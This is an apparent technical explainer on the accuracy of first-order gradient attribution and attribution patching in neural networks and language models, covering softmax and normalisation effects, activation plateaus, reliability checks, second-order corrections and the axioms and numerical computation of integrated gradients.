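A first-order decomposition taken at the starting point attributes too little change to features that only have an effect together, and too much to features that can replace each other. When x and y both go from 0 to 1, ReLU(x + y − 1) rises from 0 to 1, but only because both features change. Its slopes at the start are 0, so the decomposition predicts no change. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) also rises from 0 to 1, but either feature alone is enough to cause the full rise. Its slopes at the start are both 1, so the decomposition predicts a change of 2. Correcting the total does not determine how to divide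 the joint effect between the features.

### Softmax and normalisation in language models

All of these shapes occur inside transformers, the networks behind most language models. Each attention head compares the current position in the text with earlier ones and gives each earlier position a score. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the information at those positions.

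Kramár and colleagues point out that if only one score changes, its weight s follows a sigmoid curve. The slope of this curve is s(1 − s), which is close to zero at both ends. Suppose a position has a weight of 0.01 and patching raises its score by 5. The slope is 0.0099, so the first-order estimate is that the weight rises by 0.05. It actually rises by 0.59, to 0.60. A small weight s becomes large only after its score has risen by about log(1/s), which is 4.6 in this case. If the score had risen by only 1, the weight would have stayed below 0.03.

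Kramár and colleagues found signs of this in Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. They ranked its components by true effect and by the effect that attribution patching estimated. Many of the important components that attribution patching ranked low were queries and keys, the activations from which a head computes its scores. Patching many of these changed the attention weights greatly. When they recomputed the softmax exactly and used slopes only for the rest of the network, they missed far fewer important components. This is good evidence that the softmax caused much of the error for queries and keys.

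The softmax also creates joint effects between positions, because a weight can rise only if others fall. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) examines what happens when several positions hold nearly the same information. Let gⱼ be the slope of the output in the weight of position j. From the derivatives of the softmax, the slope in the score of that position is

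sⱼ × (gⱼ − weighted average of all the g's)

If every position with a noticeable weight has about the same g, this is close to zero, however large g is.

For example, suppose two positions both hold the name the model needs, each with a weight of 0.495, and a third, irrelevant position has a weight of 0.01. The output is 10 times the combined weight of the two useful positions, or 9.9. Lowering the score of one useful position by 10 reduces the output by only 0.1, since most of its weight moves to the other copy of the name. Lowering both scores by 10 reduces the output by almost 9.9, but the first-order estimate of that reduction is about 1. The small slopes give a reasonable estimate when only one position changes, but not when both do.

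Cancellation is another source of error. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects may have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. Estimating the indirect effect as −9.9, an error of 10%, reduces the estimated total to 0.1. Kramár and colleagues examined three important neurons whose effects attribution patching had badly underestimated, but which were recovered by a method designed to disrupt cancellation. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among its indirect effects.

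Normalisation layers divide an activation by a measure of its overall size, so each entry's effect levels off as that entry grows. If an activation has two entries, u and 1, and the layer divides by its length, the first entry becomes u/√(u² + 1). When u goes from 0 to 3, this rises by 0.95, but the slope at u = 0 gives an estimate of 3. When u goes from 3 back to 0, the slope at u = 3 gives an estimated fall of only 0.09.

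Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested how much normalisation matters by removing it from the GPT-2 models in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the division in each normalisation layer with a fixed factor, one layer at a time, and trained the model briefly after each removal to let it adapt. They then tested direct logit attribution, a simpler first-order method that estimates what a component adds to the logits directly, excluding its effect through later components. In the smallest GPT-2, the method's average error fell from 49% of the average true effect to zero. The error was 58% in a control model that had the same extra training but kept its normalisation layers, so the extra training did not cause the improvement. The error is zero by design, because once normalisation is removed, nothing non-linear lies between a component's direct contribution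 and the logits.

Baroni and colleagues ran attribution patching on 480 prompts similar to the one about John and Mary, and the errors were about the same with and without normalisation. Other non-linear parts of the network must therefore produce most of the error in that setting. The result comes from one small model and one task, and the retrained network may have become more curved elsewhere, which would compensate for the removed normalisation layers.

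Zhang and Wang likewise locate the main source of error in the rest of the network, away from the component being patched. Consider a neuron with input z and output f(z), which the later layers turn into the measured output M. The curvature of M in z is

M′ × f″(z) + M″ × f′(z)²

where M′ and M″ are the slope and curvature of M in the neuron's output. The left-hand term comes from the neuron's own bend, and the right-hand term from everything downstream. Across three families of models, Zhang and Wang found that the full curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as f″(z), with almost no correlation between them (r = 0.04). This comparison probably overstates the gap, because it uses f″(z) without the factor M′. A neuron whose output has a large effect on M will have a large full curvature even if only its own bend is responsible. Still, a correction based only on f″(z) leaves out the downstream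 term entirely. The success of the exact softmax for queries and keys does not contradict this, since the softmax is itself downstream of them.

### Errors that do not grow smoothly

The bound on the remainder grows steadily with the size of the change, but the remainder does not always. If the function is linear except for a single kink, the remainder is zero up to the kink and then grows in proportion to the distance past it. The remainder can also shrink back to zero. For example, the function a³ − 2a² + a has a slope of 1 at a = 0, so the first-order prediction for a change from 0 to a is a. At a = 1, the prediction is 1 but the true change is 0. At a = 2, both are 2, and at a = 3, the prediction is 3 but the true change is 12. The first-order prediction can therefore be accurate for one change and inaccurate for a smaller one.

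### Flat regions around language model activations

Experiments suggest that a language model's output often changes abruptly when an activation moves from its value on one text to its value on another. Most of these experiments are on the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position in the text. Every layer adds its output to this list.

In an early study, *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took two prompts and replaced the residual stream after the first layer, at the last position, with a blend of its values from the two. They varied the blend from one prompt to the other through 50 evenly spaced values. For each blend, they measured how far the final layer's activations had moved from those of the first prompt. They tested OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

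For dissimilar prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" replacing "very", the distance stayed almost flat, jumped sharply and then stayed flat again. For similar prompts, such as one about a cloud of "mist" and another about a cloud of "dust", the distance grew nearly in proportion to the blend. On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. Models with random weights responded almost linearly.

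A typical path between dissimilar prompts crossed only one such jump, yet hundreds or thousands of units in the final layer of the smallest Qwen2 model changed sign between the path's ends. The number of units that switch is therefore a poor predictor of the size of the error, and most of the kinks must be small or largely cancel.

The distance at which the output changes fastest depends on the direction of the change. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) pushed activations in the smallest GPT-2 in steps of 0.5, with 1,000 pushes towards activations from other texts and 1,000 towards random points with the same average and spread. The response was steepest at an average distance of about 21 towards real activations and 26 towards random points. These are large changes, since the activations typically have a length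 of about 56.

The effect also appears in newer models. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception to their results. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated an early activation towards a chosen direction without changing its length and measured how far the activations near the end of the network moved, taking the median over 30 short texts. The response stayed small at first, which they call an activation plateau. They recorded the angle at which the response passed a threshold, normally half the largest response they could reach in the weaker of two directions.

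Some of the directions had a recognisable meaning, such as the average difference between sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home", and others were random. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also pushed towards mixtures of two directions and summarised the results with an exponent p. If only the overall size of a push matters, after allowing for how sensitive the model is to each direction, p is 2. A higher value means that a mixture has to go further than a pure direction to leave the plateau. The mean was 2.42 for 318 pairs of meaningful directions in Gemma-2-9B and 2.03 for random ones, and p stayed above 2 for meaningful directions in all six models. For two equally strong directions, an exponent of 2.4 means that an even mixture has to go only about 6% further.

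In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved along circles passing through pairs of real activations in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, and measured how quickly the output of later layers changed. Real activations sat in separate regions where the output changed slowly, with a fast stretch between them that the paper calls a velocity barrier. Artificial activations with similar statistics mostly shared one slow region. The height of the barrier alone distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with scores of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Patching replaces one real activation with another, so it may cross such a barrier. The slopes can then be small at both ends, as in the function that was flat at 0 and at 3.

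These studies measure the distance activations moved, not whether the move favoured one answer or another, so two changes with opposite effects on the output would both count as positive. The curves therefore cannot be read as shares of an output change, and a plateau in distance does not prove that attribution patching fails for a particular pair of answers. Some direct evidence comes from Janiak and colleagues, who also plotted the logit difference between the two prompts' most likely next words for three pairs of dissimilar prompts. It followed much the same pattern as the distance, flat at first, then steep, then flat again.

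### A measured range of nearly linear response

Other experiments have found that the first-order estimate works well within limits. *Transformer Field Theory* (Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez, 2026) treats a patch as a small push on the residual stream and tests how large the push can be before the response stops being linear in versions of GPT-2. In the main test, the prompt is a list of countries and capitals ending in "The capital of Spain is", and the output is the logit for "Madrid" minus the logit for "London". This difference is a signed output of the kind that a decomposition divides across input features.

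They use two measures of error. Relative nonlinearity compares the true response to a push with the straight-line prediction:

|true response − predicted response| / |predicted response|

Superposition error compares the response to two pushes made together with the sum of the responses to each push alone:

|response to both − response to one − response to the other| / (|response to one| + |response to the other|)

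When a and b both rise from 1 to 2 in the worked function, the first-order prediction is 3 but the output rises by 7. The error is 4, so the relative nonlinearity is 4/3. The output rises by 3 when only a changes and by 1 when only b changes. These sum to 4, which is 3 less than the joint response, so the superposition error is 3/4. For the additive function 2a − a² + b, the superposition error is always zero, even where the first-order share of a has the wrong sign. A low superposition error therefore rules out large joint effects between the two changes but does not show that the first-order shares are accurate.

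Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez pushed the last position after layer 7 in two directions, separately and together, using positive and negative pushes of various sizes. Both errors stayed mostly below 0.20 over the range shown. The exceptions were mainly tiny pushes, where dividing by a response close to zero inflates the ratio. They describe the linear range as bounded, with errors increasing beyond it, but they show its limits only on a plot, so the range is hard to compare with the size of an ordinary patch. When they varied the place and direction of the push, the slopes generally predicted the response well, though at one of the four places they chose as illustrations, the response departed strongly from the straight line.

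They also tested changes taken from real prompts. For 20 pairs such as "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of France is", they added the difference between the two activations after layer 10 of the smallest GPT-2, scaled by different amounts. The first-order prediction was close for most pairs, and the median relative error stayed small. This case favours the first-order prediction because the prompts differ only in the country and little of the twelve-layer network is left after layer 10 to make the response non-linear.

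The plateau experiments mostly changed activations after the first or second layer, often between unrelated texts, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that plateaus become more pronounced as more layers follow the change. Janiak and colleagues also found nearly straight curves for similar prompts. The results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that first-order shares are safest for late activations and closely matched prompts. When an experimenter patches whole activations, the two prompts determine the size of the change, so the experimenter can reduce it only by choosing prompts that differ as little as the question allows.

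## Testing whether a first-order decomposition can be trusted

The slopes at one point don't show how the model behaves away from that point, so testing a first-order decomposition requires extra runs of the model. The five checks below are ordered roughly by how much computation they require. Each can miss errors that another catches.

### Comparing the totals

The check that needs the least compute is to calculate the remainder, which takes one run of the model at the end point. For the worked function a²b, going from (1, 1) to (2, 2), the remainder is 4 out of a change of 7, so the decomposition fails. In a language model, the same check works for one layer at a time. The experimenter patches all the attention heads of a layer in one run and compares the effect with the sum of their attribution-patching estimates.

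A large remainder proves that the shares are incomplete, but a small one is much weaker evidence that they are correct, because errors in different shares can cancel. For example, when a and b both go from 1 to 2, the function a² − b² has starting slopes of 2 and −2, so the first-order shares are 2 and −2. They add up to 0, which is the true output change. But the function is additive, so the true shares are the changes in its two terms, 3 and −3. Both first-order shares are therefore a third too small.

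The comparison is also no test of integrated gradients, whose shares add up by construction. There, a mismatch only reveals numerical error.

### Sweeping the size of the change

The next check is to move from the start point to the end point in steps, run the model at each step, and plot the output against the straight line that the first-order shares predict. For the worked function, the predicted change is 0.75 against a true change of 0.95 a quarter of the way along, 1.5 against 2.38 halfway, and 3 against 7 at the end. The prediction is about a fifth too low after a quarter of the change, and the error grows after that.

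A sweep can show that a first-order prediction matches the output at the end point only by coincidence. For the earlier function a³ − 2a² + a, the prediction from a = 0 is correct at a = 2 but not at a = 1, so a sweep from 0 to 2 can reveal an error that comparing only the total changes at a = 2 would miss. A sweep also distinguishes a gradual curve from a plateau followed by a jump, although widely spaced steps can miss a narrow bump.

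For a² − b², sweeping both inputs together keeps a and b equal, so the output and the prediction both stay at 0 and the error goes undetected. Sweeping a alone would reveal it.

Relative errors can be misleading when the response is small, so Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez also report absolute errors. When they estimate a slope from measurements, they leave out the smallest perturbations because those give numerically unstable results. The measured slope should agree with the one from the backward pass. If it doesn't, the likely causes are a programming error, rounding or a kink at the start point.

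### Changing features singly and together

Running the model with features changed one at a time and then together separates curvature from joint effects. In the worked function, the separate changes raise the output by 3 and 1, and the combined change raises it by 7, so 3 of the remainder of 4 is a joint effect and the other 1 is curvature in a. The split matters because better slopes can fix the error from curvature, while the joint effect needs a rule for dividing it between the features.

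Changing each feature alone also exposes the cancellation in a² − b², because the two changes give 3 and −3. The test needs to compare these single results with the first-order shares as well as with the combined result, because for an additive function the single results add up to the combined result even when the shares are wrong.

The joint effect accounts for a smaller share of the total change when the inputs change less. If a and b each rise by 0.1, the joint effect is 0.021 out of a total change of 0.331, or 6%, compared with 43% for the full step. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez note that two perpendicular pushes of equal length combine into a push about 1.4 times as long as either, so the combined run tests a larger change than either single run.

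Testing each feature on its own takes one run per feature. Splitting the features into two groups reduces this to three runs, but joint effects can cancel out. For example, if a, b and c each start at 0 and can change to 1, the function ab − ac stays at 0 when only one of them changes or when all three do, but rises to 1 when a and b change without c. Testing all pairs would find this, but an image has far too many pairs to test.

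### The reliability score

Zhang and Wang propose a score that needs no exact patching. It divides the second-order term, which is the largest part of the error for small changes, by the first-order estimate:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |first-order estimate|

Here δ is the list of changes and H is the Hessian at the start point. The product δᵀHδ is the sum of the Hessian's entries, each multiplied by the changes in its two features. Despite the name, a high score means a less reliable estimate. At a score of 1, the omitted term is as large as the estimate and could double or cancel it.

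Suppose a and b in the worked function are two entries of one activation and both rise by s. The first-order estimate is 3s. At (1, 1), the Hessian entries are 2 for a with itself, 2 for a with b (counted twice), and 0 for b with itself. So δᵀHδ is 6s², and dividing half of that by the estimate gives a score of s. The true error, as a fraction of the estimate, is s + s²/3. For a step of 0.1, the score is 0.1 and the true error is 0.103. For the full step, they are 1 and 1.33.

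The difference of s²/3 comes from the third-order term. Zhang and Wang prove that the true relative error lies between 1 − α and 1 + α times the score, where α depends on how fast the Hessian changes along the path. For the full step in the worked function, α is 0.36, so the relative error lies between 0.64 and 1.36.

Writing out the Hessian for 30,000 features would take 900 million entries. The score only needs the Hessian-vector product Hδ, which says how fast each slope changes as the inputs move in the direction δ. Two backward passes are enough:

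1. Compute the gradient with one backward pass, keeping a record of the calculation so that the program can differentiate it again.
2. Multiply each slope by the change in its feature, treating the changes as constants, and add up the products to get a single number.
3. Run a second backward pass from that number. The resulting slopes are Hδ.
4. Multiply these by the changes again and add up, which gives δᵀHδ.

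The gradient of the worked function is (2ab, a²), so when both changes equal 1, the number in step 2 is 2ab + a². Its slopes at (1, 1) are 4 and 2, which add up to 6. Half of that is 3, and dividing it by the first-order estimate, which is also 3, gives a score of 1. On the language model Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang measured 2.2 seconds per prompt for this calculation, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching alone.

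Scoring a and b separately takes one product for each. The scores are 0.5 for a, which matches its true relative error (3 against an estimate of 2), and 0 for b. Neither score includes the joint effect. Zhang and Wang also describe a shortcut that computes one product for all components together and reads off each component's part. In the worked function these parts are 4 and 2, whereas the separate products give 2 and 0, because the shortcut mixes in the joint effect. Zhang and colleagues use random signs to average out such terms. With the signs (+, +) the parts are 4 and 2. With (+, −), after multiplying each part by its own sign, they are 0 and −2. The averages are 2 and 0, the same as the separate products. Averaging takes more draws of random signs when there are many components, and strong joint effects make the result noisier.

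The score is misleading when the first-order estimate is close to zero. A component with an estimate of 0.001 and a second-order term of 0.002 has a score of 2, although both numbers may be negligible. For the product ab starting at (0, 0), the estimate is zero and the score is undefined. Zhang and Wang flag such cases automatically and recommend judging them by the absolute size of the error.

A large third-order term is more dangerous because it can make a bad estimate look safe. In the earlier example of a logit rising from 0 to 4, the first-order shares added up to more than twice the true change in probability. Yet the score is 0, because the sigmoid has no curvature at a logit of 0. Recomputing the score halfway along, at a logit of 2, gives 1.5 and reveals the problem. The score is also 0 for a ReLU network, however many kinks the change crosses, because the Hessian is zero inside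 each linear region.

In GPT-2, Zhang and Wang estimated that the Hessian changes fastest for activations in the first layer, at a median rate of 0.065, compared with 0.0001 in the last. The score therefore needs the most caution in GPT-2's early layers, though Gemma-2-2B showed no such steady trend. They suggest treating an estimate as suspect when its score exceeds a threshold between 0.1 and 0.3. In their tests, this caught most large errors but also flagged many sound estimates. The second-order term can also be added to the estimate as a correction.

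### Measuring a sample exactly

The last check is to measure the effects of some features exactly and compare them with their estimates. The choice of features matters because, in the worked function, measuring only b would suggest that the estimates are perfect.

One can measure the features with the largest estimates, as Kramár and colleagues do after ranking components by attribution patching. This reveals components that were ranked too high, but not important ones that were ranked too low. The errors in the largest estimates also don't represent the errors in the rest. When Zhang and colleagues shifted all the unmeasured estimates by the median error of the largest ones, the average error rose in eight of nine settings, nearly doubling in one.

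They instead sort the components by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and draw the same number at random from each group. In tests on Gemma-2-9B, samples of 32 or 64 components gave better corrections than samples of 16, but increasing the sample to 128 did not consistently improve them further. Such a sample estimates the typical error well but can easily miss rare large errors. In a GPT-2 example from the same paper, four components accounted for 80% of the error. If the same were true of four neurons in a layer of 14,336, a sample of 64 would have less than a 2% chance of including any of them.

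To estimate how large a missed effect could be, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of components. They estimate each component's effect as the average result of the subsets that include it minus the average of those that don't. After setting aside the 1,024 components with the largest estimates, they use a statistical test to calculate an upper limit on the effect of any that remain. In one experiment, the limit settled fairly early at the effect of the largest component that the ranking had missed. In another, where the ranking had missed no large effects, the limit kept falling as they added runs.

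This method assumes that effects roughly add up. In the worked function, if each feature has a 50% chance of being in a subset, the estimate for a is (3 + 7)/2 − (0 + 1)/2 = 4.5, although its effect alone is 3. With a 10% chance, the estimate is 3.3. Smaller subsets reduce the bias from joint effects, but each feature appears in fewer runs.

### Sensitivity-n

The shares themselves can also be tested on subsets of features. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) defines a property called Sensitivity-n. A method has this property if, for every set of n features, their shares add up to the change in output from setting those features back to their start values. When n is the total number of features, Sensitivity-n is the same as completeness.

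If features have joint effects, no set of single numbers, one per feature, can pass this test for every n. In the worked function at (2, 2), setting a back to 1 lowers the output by 6, setting b back lowers it by 4, and setting both back lowers it by 7. Passing for n = 1 requires shares of 6 and 4, which add up to 10, but passing for n = 2 requires shares that add up to 7.

Ancona and colleagues assume in their proof that every non-linear model has two features whose removal effects do not add up. This is not true of additive functions such as a² + b, for which the natural shares of 3 and 1 pass the test for every n. First-order shares still fail on this function, but a method that computes the exact effect of switching each feature passes.

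*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) studies how small the total error over all subsets can be. In the worked function, the effects of switching on a, b and both are 3, 1 and 7. For any two shares, the errors on these three subsets add up to at least 3, the size of the joint effect. The first-order shares of 2 and 1 have a total error of 5. For a sum of two products that share some features, You and colleagues calculate that the smallest possible total error grows exponentially with the number of features. But the number of subsets also grows exponentially. With 30 features, giving every feature a share of zero produces a total error of 2,048 over about a billion subsets, an average of about 0.000002 per subset. The result therefore shows that no set of shares is perfect, but not that the typical error is large.

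Ancona and colleagues draw 100 random feature subsets of each size and correlate each subset's summed shares with the measured effect of removing it. Shares calculated by removing one feature at a time had the highest correlation for small subsets, but that correlation fell as the subsets grew. On a shallow network that classifies film reviews, all the methods had correlations near 1 for almost every subset size, which indicates that the network was nearly linear on this task. Doubling every share leaves the correlation unchanged, so the test should also compare the actual amounts.

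### An order of checks for limited compute

With a budget of about 50 runs of the model, a sensible order is:

1. Compare the totals, which takes one run. If the remainder is too large for the purpose, stop and use another method.
2. Run the model a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along.
3. If the model is smooth, compute the reliability score for the whole change, at the start and again halfway.
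4. Change the five features with the largest shares singly, then all together.
5. Measure 32 more features, spread evenly over large and small estimates.

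## Correcting the shares with curvature and with slopes along a path

One way to correct first-order shares is to use the curvature at the start point to estimate how the slopes will change. Another is to measure the slopes at more points along the path and average them, which leads to integrated gradients.

### Adding the second-order term

The second-order correction adds ½δᵀHδ to the first-order total. This term is the numerator of the reliability score with its sign kept. For the worked function a²b, going from (1, 1) to (2, 2), it equals 3, so the total rises from 3 to 6. The true change is 7, and the third-order term accounts for the remaining 1.

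The 1 that comes from the curvature of a² belongs to a. Splitting the 2 from the cross term evenly gives corrected shares of 4 and 2. In general, an even split of every cross term gives

share of feature i = change in i × (slope in i + ½ × entry i of Hδ)

Here Hδ is (4, 2), so the shares are 2 + 2 = 4 and 1 + 1 = 2. The two backward passes used for the reliability score already produce Hδ, so correcting the shares of all features takes almost no extra computation.

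Estimating activation patching requires a different correction, because patching changes one component at a time and so involves no cross terms between components. Corrected separately, a gets 2 + 1 = 3 and b gets 1, which are the exact patching effects. Each component's correction takes one Hessian-vector product, so Zhang and Wang correct only the components whose reliability score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the second-order terms they leave out add up to at most a tenth of the summed sizes of the uncorrected estimates, though there are also third-order errors. Zhang and Wang also tried a shortcut that uses only a neuron's own curvature and ignores the rest of the network, but it produced errors above 750%, which is worse than no correction.

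Even the full correction can overshoot, because it assumes that the function keeps bending at the same rate however far the inputs move, while many functions level off. Suppose a logit rises from −2 to 4, so that the probability rises from 0.119 to 0.982, a change of 0.863. The first-order estimate of this change is 0.63. The sigmoid bends upwards at −2, and over a distance of 6 the second-order term adds 1.44. The corrected estimate is therefore 2.07, which is much less accurate than the first-order estimate and impossible, since a probability cannot change by more than 1.

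Doubling the change multiplies the leading error of the first-order estimate by four and the leading error of the second-order estimate by eight. The second-order correction therefore helps most where the first-order estimate was already fairly good. On one task with Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found that the correction roughly doubled the error.

### Taking the change in steps

Their answer is to divide the change into K equal steps and correct each one with the curvature at its own starting point:

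1. Set the step s to δ/K, the current point to the start point, and the total to 0.
2. Run the model forward at the current point, then get the slopes and Hs there from two backward passes, as for the reliability score.
3. Multiply the slopes by the entries of s and add up the products. This is the first-order estimate for the step.
4. Multiply the entries of Hs by those of s, add up and halve the result.
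5. Add the numbers from steps 3 and 4 to the total, and move the current point by s.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the current point reaches the end point.

With two steps, the path for the worked function passes through (1.5, 1.5). The first step contributes 1.5 from slopes and 0.75 from curvature, and the second contributes 3.375 and 1.125. The total is 6.75, with 4.5 going to a and 2.25 to b. Each of K steps has an error of 1/K³, so the total error is 1/K², which is 1 for one step, 0.25 for two and 0.01 for ten. Zhang and Wang prove that the error is at most proportional to 1/K² whenever the Hessian's rate of change along the path is bounded. When the logit rises from −2 to 4, using five steps instead of one lowers the estimate from 2.07 to 0.88.

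The method takes two backward passes per step, and the second may not be worth computing for a smooth function. The slopes at (1.5, 1.5) alone also gave shares of 4.5 and 2.25, with one backward pass instead of four. Using four passes at the midpoints of four short steps gives a total that differs from the true change by only 0.016. Curvature is more useful when the correction has to be computed at the start point alone, and it can also show when an estimate is unreliable.

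### Integrated gradients

With enough short steps, the curvature term becomes unnecessary, because the slopes barely change within a step. Integrated gradients is the limit of this method as the number of steps goes to infinity.

Its derivation takes three lines. As before, let φ(t) be the output a fraction t of the way along the straight line from x′ to x. The fundamental theorem of calculus says that adding up a function's rate of change gives its total change:

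f(x) − f(x′) = ∫₀¹ φ′(t) dt

By the chain rule, the rate of change is the sum of each feature's slope times its change:

φ′(t) = Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ (at x′ + t(x − x′)) × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

Integrating this sum term by term leaves one number for each feature:

share of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (at x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The integral is the feature's average slope along the line, so the formula differs from the first-order one only in using this average instead of the slope at one point. The shares are complete by construction.

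For the worked function, both inputs equal 1 + t along the line, so the slope in a is 2(1 + t)² and the slope in b is (1 + t)². The average of (1 + t)² from t = 0 to t = 1 is 7/3. The shares are therefore 14/3 (about 4.67) for a and 7/3 (about 2.33) for b, which add up to 7.

Averaging the slope also works when the function is flat along part of the path. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), for x going from 0 to 2, has slope 1 over the first half of the path and slope 0 over the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the change in x, which is 2, gives a share of 1, equal to the true change in output. The slopes at the two ends gave shares of 2 and 0.

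Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give a rule that shows how the method treats joint effects. If the output is a product of powers of the changes, integrated gradients divides it in proportion to the exponents. With u and v for the changes in a and b, the worked function is

(1 + u)²(1 + v) = 1 + 2u + u² + v + 2uv + u²v

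When u and v both equal 1, a gets the 2 from 2u and the 1 from u², and b gets the 1 from v. They split the 2 from 2uv evenly, and a gets 2/3 of the 1 from u²v while b gets 1/3. The totals are the same 14/3 for a and 7/3 for b. The second-order shares of 4 and 2 are the integrated gradients of every term except u²v.

### Which axioms lead to the straight line

The derivation works for any smooth path between the two points, as long as each slope is multiplied by the feature's movement along that path. Sundararajan and colleagues call the resulting methods path methods. For the worked function, changing a first and then b gives shares of 3 for a and 4 for b, while changing b first gives 6 for a and 1 for b. Both pairs add up to the full change of 7, so completeness alone does not justify preferring 14/3 and 7/3.

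Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line in two steps. They first listed four axioms: completeness, linearity, no share for a feature that the model ignores, and shares that depend only on the function, not on the program that computes it. (Some methods that pass modified slopes back layer by layer, such as DeepLIFT, break the last axiom.) They concluded that only path methods satisfy all four, citing a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman about dividing the cost of a joint project. They then added symmetry, which requires two features to get equal shares if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal start values and equal end values. They argued that the straight line is the only path that guarantees this. Economists had long known the resulting method as the Aumann–Shapley method of sharing costs.

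Both parts needed correction. In Janzing and colleagues' statement of Friedman's theorem, the axioms allow weighted averages of path methods as well as single paths, and some of these averages also satisfy symmetry. Averaging the a-first and b-first paths gives 4.5 and 2.5, which are the Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues had acknowledged this possibility in a remark.

A further gap remained because cost sharing assumes things that do not hold for machine-learning models. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close it with an axiom they call non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative shares when moving any feature towards its end value never lowers the output. Without it, the shares could be set to twice the b-first shares minus the a-first shares. This rule is complete and linear, and it ignores irrelevant features, but for the worked function it gives 9 to a and −2 to b, although raising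 b always raises the output. With the axiom, the only rules left are averages over monotone paths, on which no feature ever turns back.

The argument for the straight line fails because the symmetry axiom applies only when two features have the same start value and the same end value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report a counterexample by Lerma and Lucas from 2021, a rule that takes the straight line in those cases and a different path otherwise. For a change from (1, 1) to (2, 3), such a rule could change a first and b afterwards.

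They fix this by requiring that linear changes of unit, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leave the shares unchanged. The path must then have the same shape for every pair of points, apart from stretching. If symmetry is also required, the straight line is the only monotone path that qualifies. They also prove alternative results that do not assume a single path from the outset. One requires shares measured from zero to be proportional to the inputs whenever the model depends only on their sum, as the return on pooled investments does. They concede that this requirement suits investments better than pixels.

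The requirement about units covers only linear conversions. For example, when (a, b) moves from (1, 1) to (2, 4), the product ab rises by 7. The straight line gives 2.5 of this rise to a and 4.5 to b, while a line that is straight in log a and log b gives them 2.33 and 4.67. Two people who measure loudness, one in decibels and the other in sound pressure, would therefore get different shares from the same model, even if both followed the axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that any single method is best for every purpose.

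The axioms matter in practice when someone has to defend a division. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), for example, applies integrated gradients to two runs of a bank's forecasting model. It points out that the shares do not depend on the order in which analysts update the inputs, but that another path could produce a different division.

### How many points to sample

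A computer cannot average infinitely many slopes, so it samples some. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the line into equal intervals and take the slopes at the far end of each. The choice of point within the interval makes a large difference to accuracy, as the totals for the worked function show:

| Slopes taken at | 2 intervals | 10 intervals | Error falls with |
|---|---|---|---|
| near end of each interval | 4.875 | 6.555 | number of intervals |
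| far end of each interval | 9.375 | 7.455 | number of intervals |
| average of both ends (trapezoidal rule) | 7.125 | 7.005 | its square |
| midpoint | 6.938 | 6.998 | its square |

The trapezoidal rule needs one more point than the others, because neighbouring intervals share their ends. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) compared the midpoint rule with an exact formula for a system of 10,000 simulated agents. The relative error fell from 0.4% with 5 points to about 0.0001% with 300, which matches the theory for smooth functions.

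Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise checking that the shares add up to the output change and adding points if they do not. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) seems to support this advice, because it proves that the gap between the sum of the shares and the output change equals the error of the numerical integral.

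But the theorem concerns the sum over all features, in which errors in single shares can cancel, as they did for a² − b². The same thing happens in real networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found a way to compute integrated gradients exactly for networks built from ReLU units and linear layers. The slopes of such a network are constant between kinks, so it is enough to find the kinks:

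1. Treat the line from start point to end point as a single piece.
2. Go through the network layer by layer. Wherever the input of a ReLU unit crosses zero, cut the piece there.
3. Compute the gradient once inside each final piece.
4. For each feature, multiply the slope in each piece by the feature's change across that piece, and add up the products.

The earlier two-unit network, 2·ReLU(x + y − 1) − ReLU(y − x), has one kink on the straight path from (2, 1) to (3, 5), a third of the way along. The slopes in x and y are 2 and 2 before the kink, and 3 and 1 after it, so their averages over the path are 8/3 and 4/3. Since x rises by 1 and y by 4, the exact shares are 2.67 and 5.33. These add up to the true change of 8, whereas the first-order shares of 2 and 8 add up to 10.

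Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the exact shares with sampled ones on three networks that classify small colour photographs. They used enough points to pass the usual check, which is that the totals roughly agree, but the sampled shares were still off by 24%, 25% and 45% on average for the three networks.

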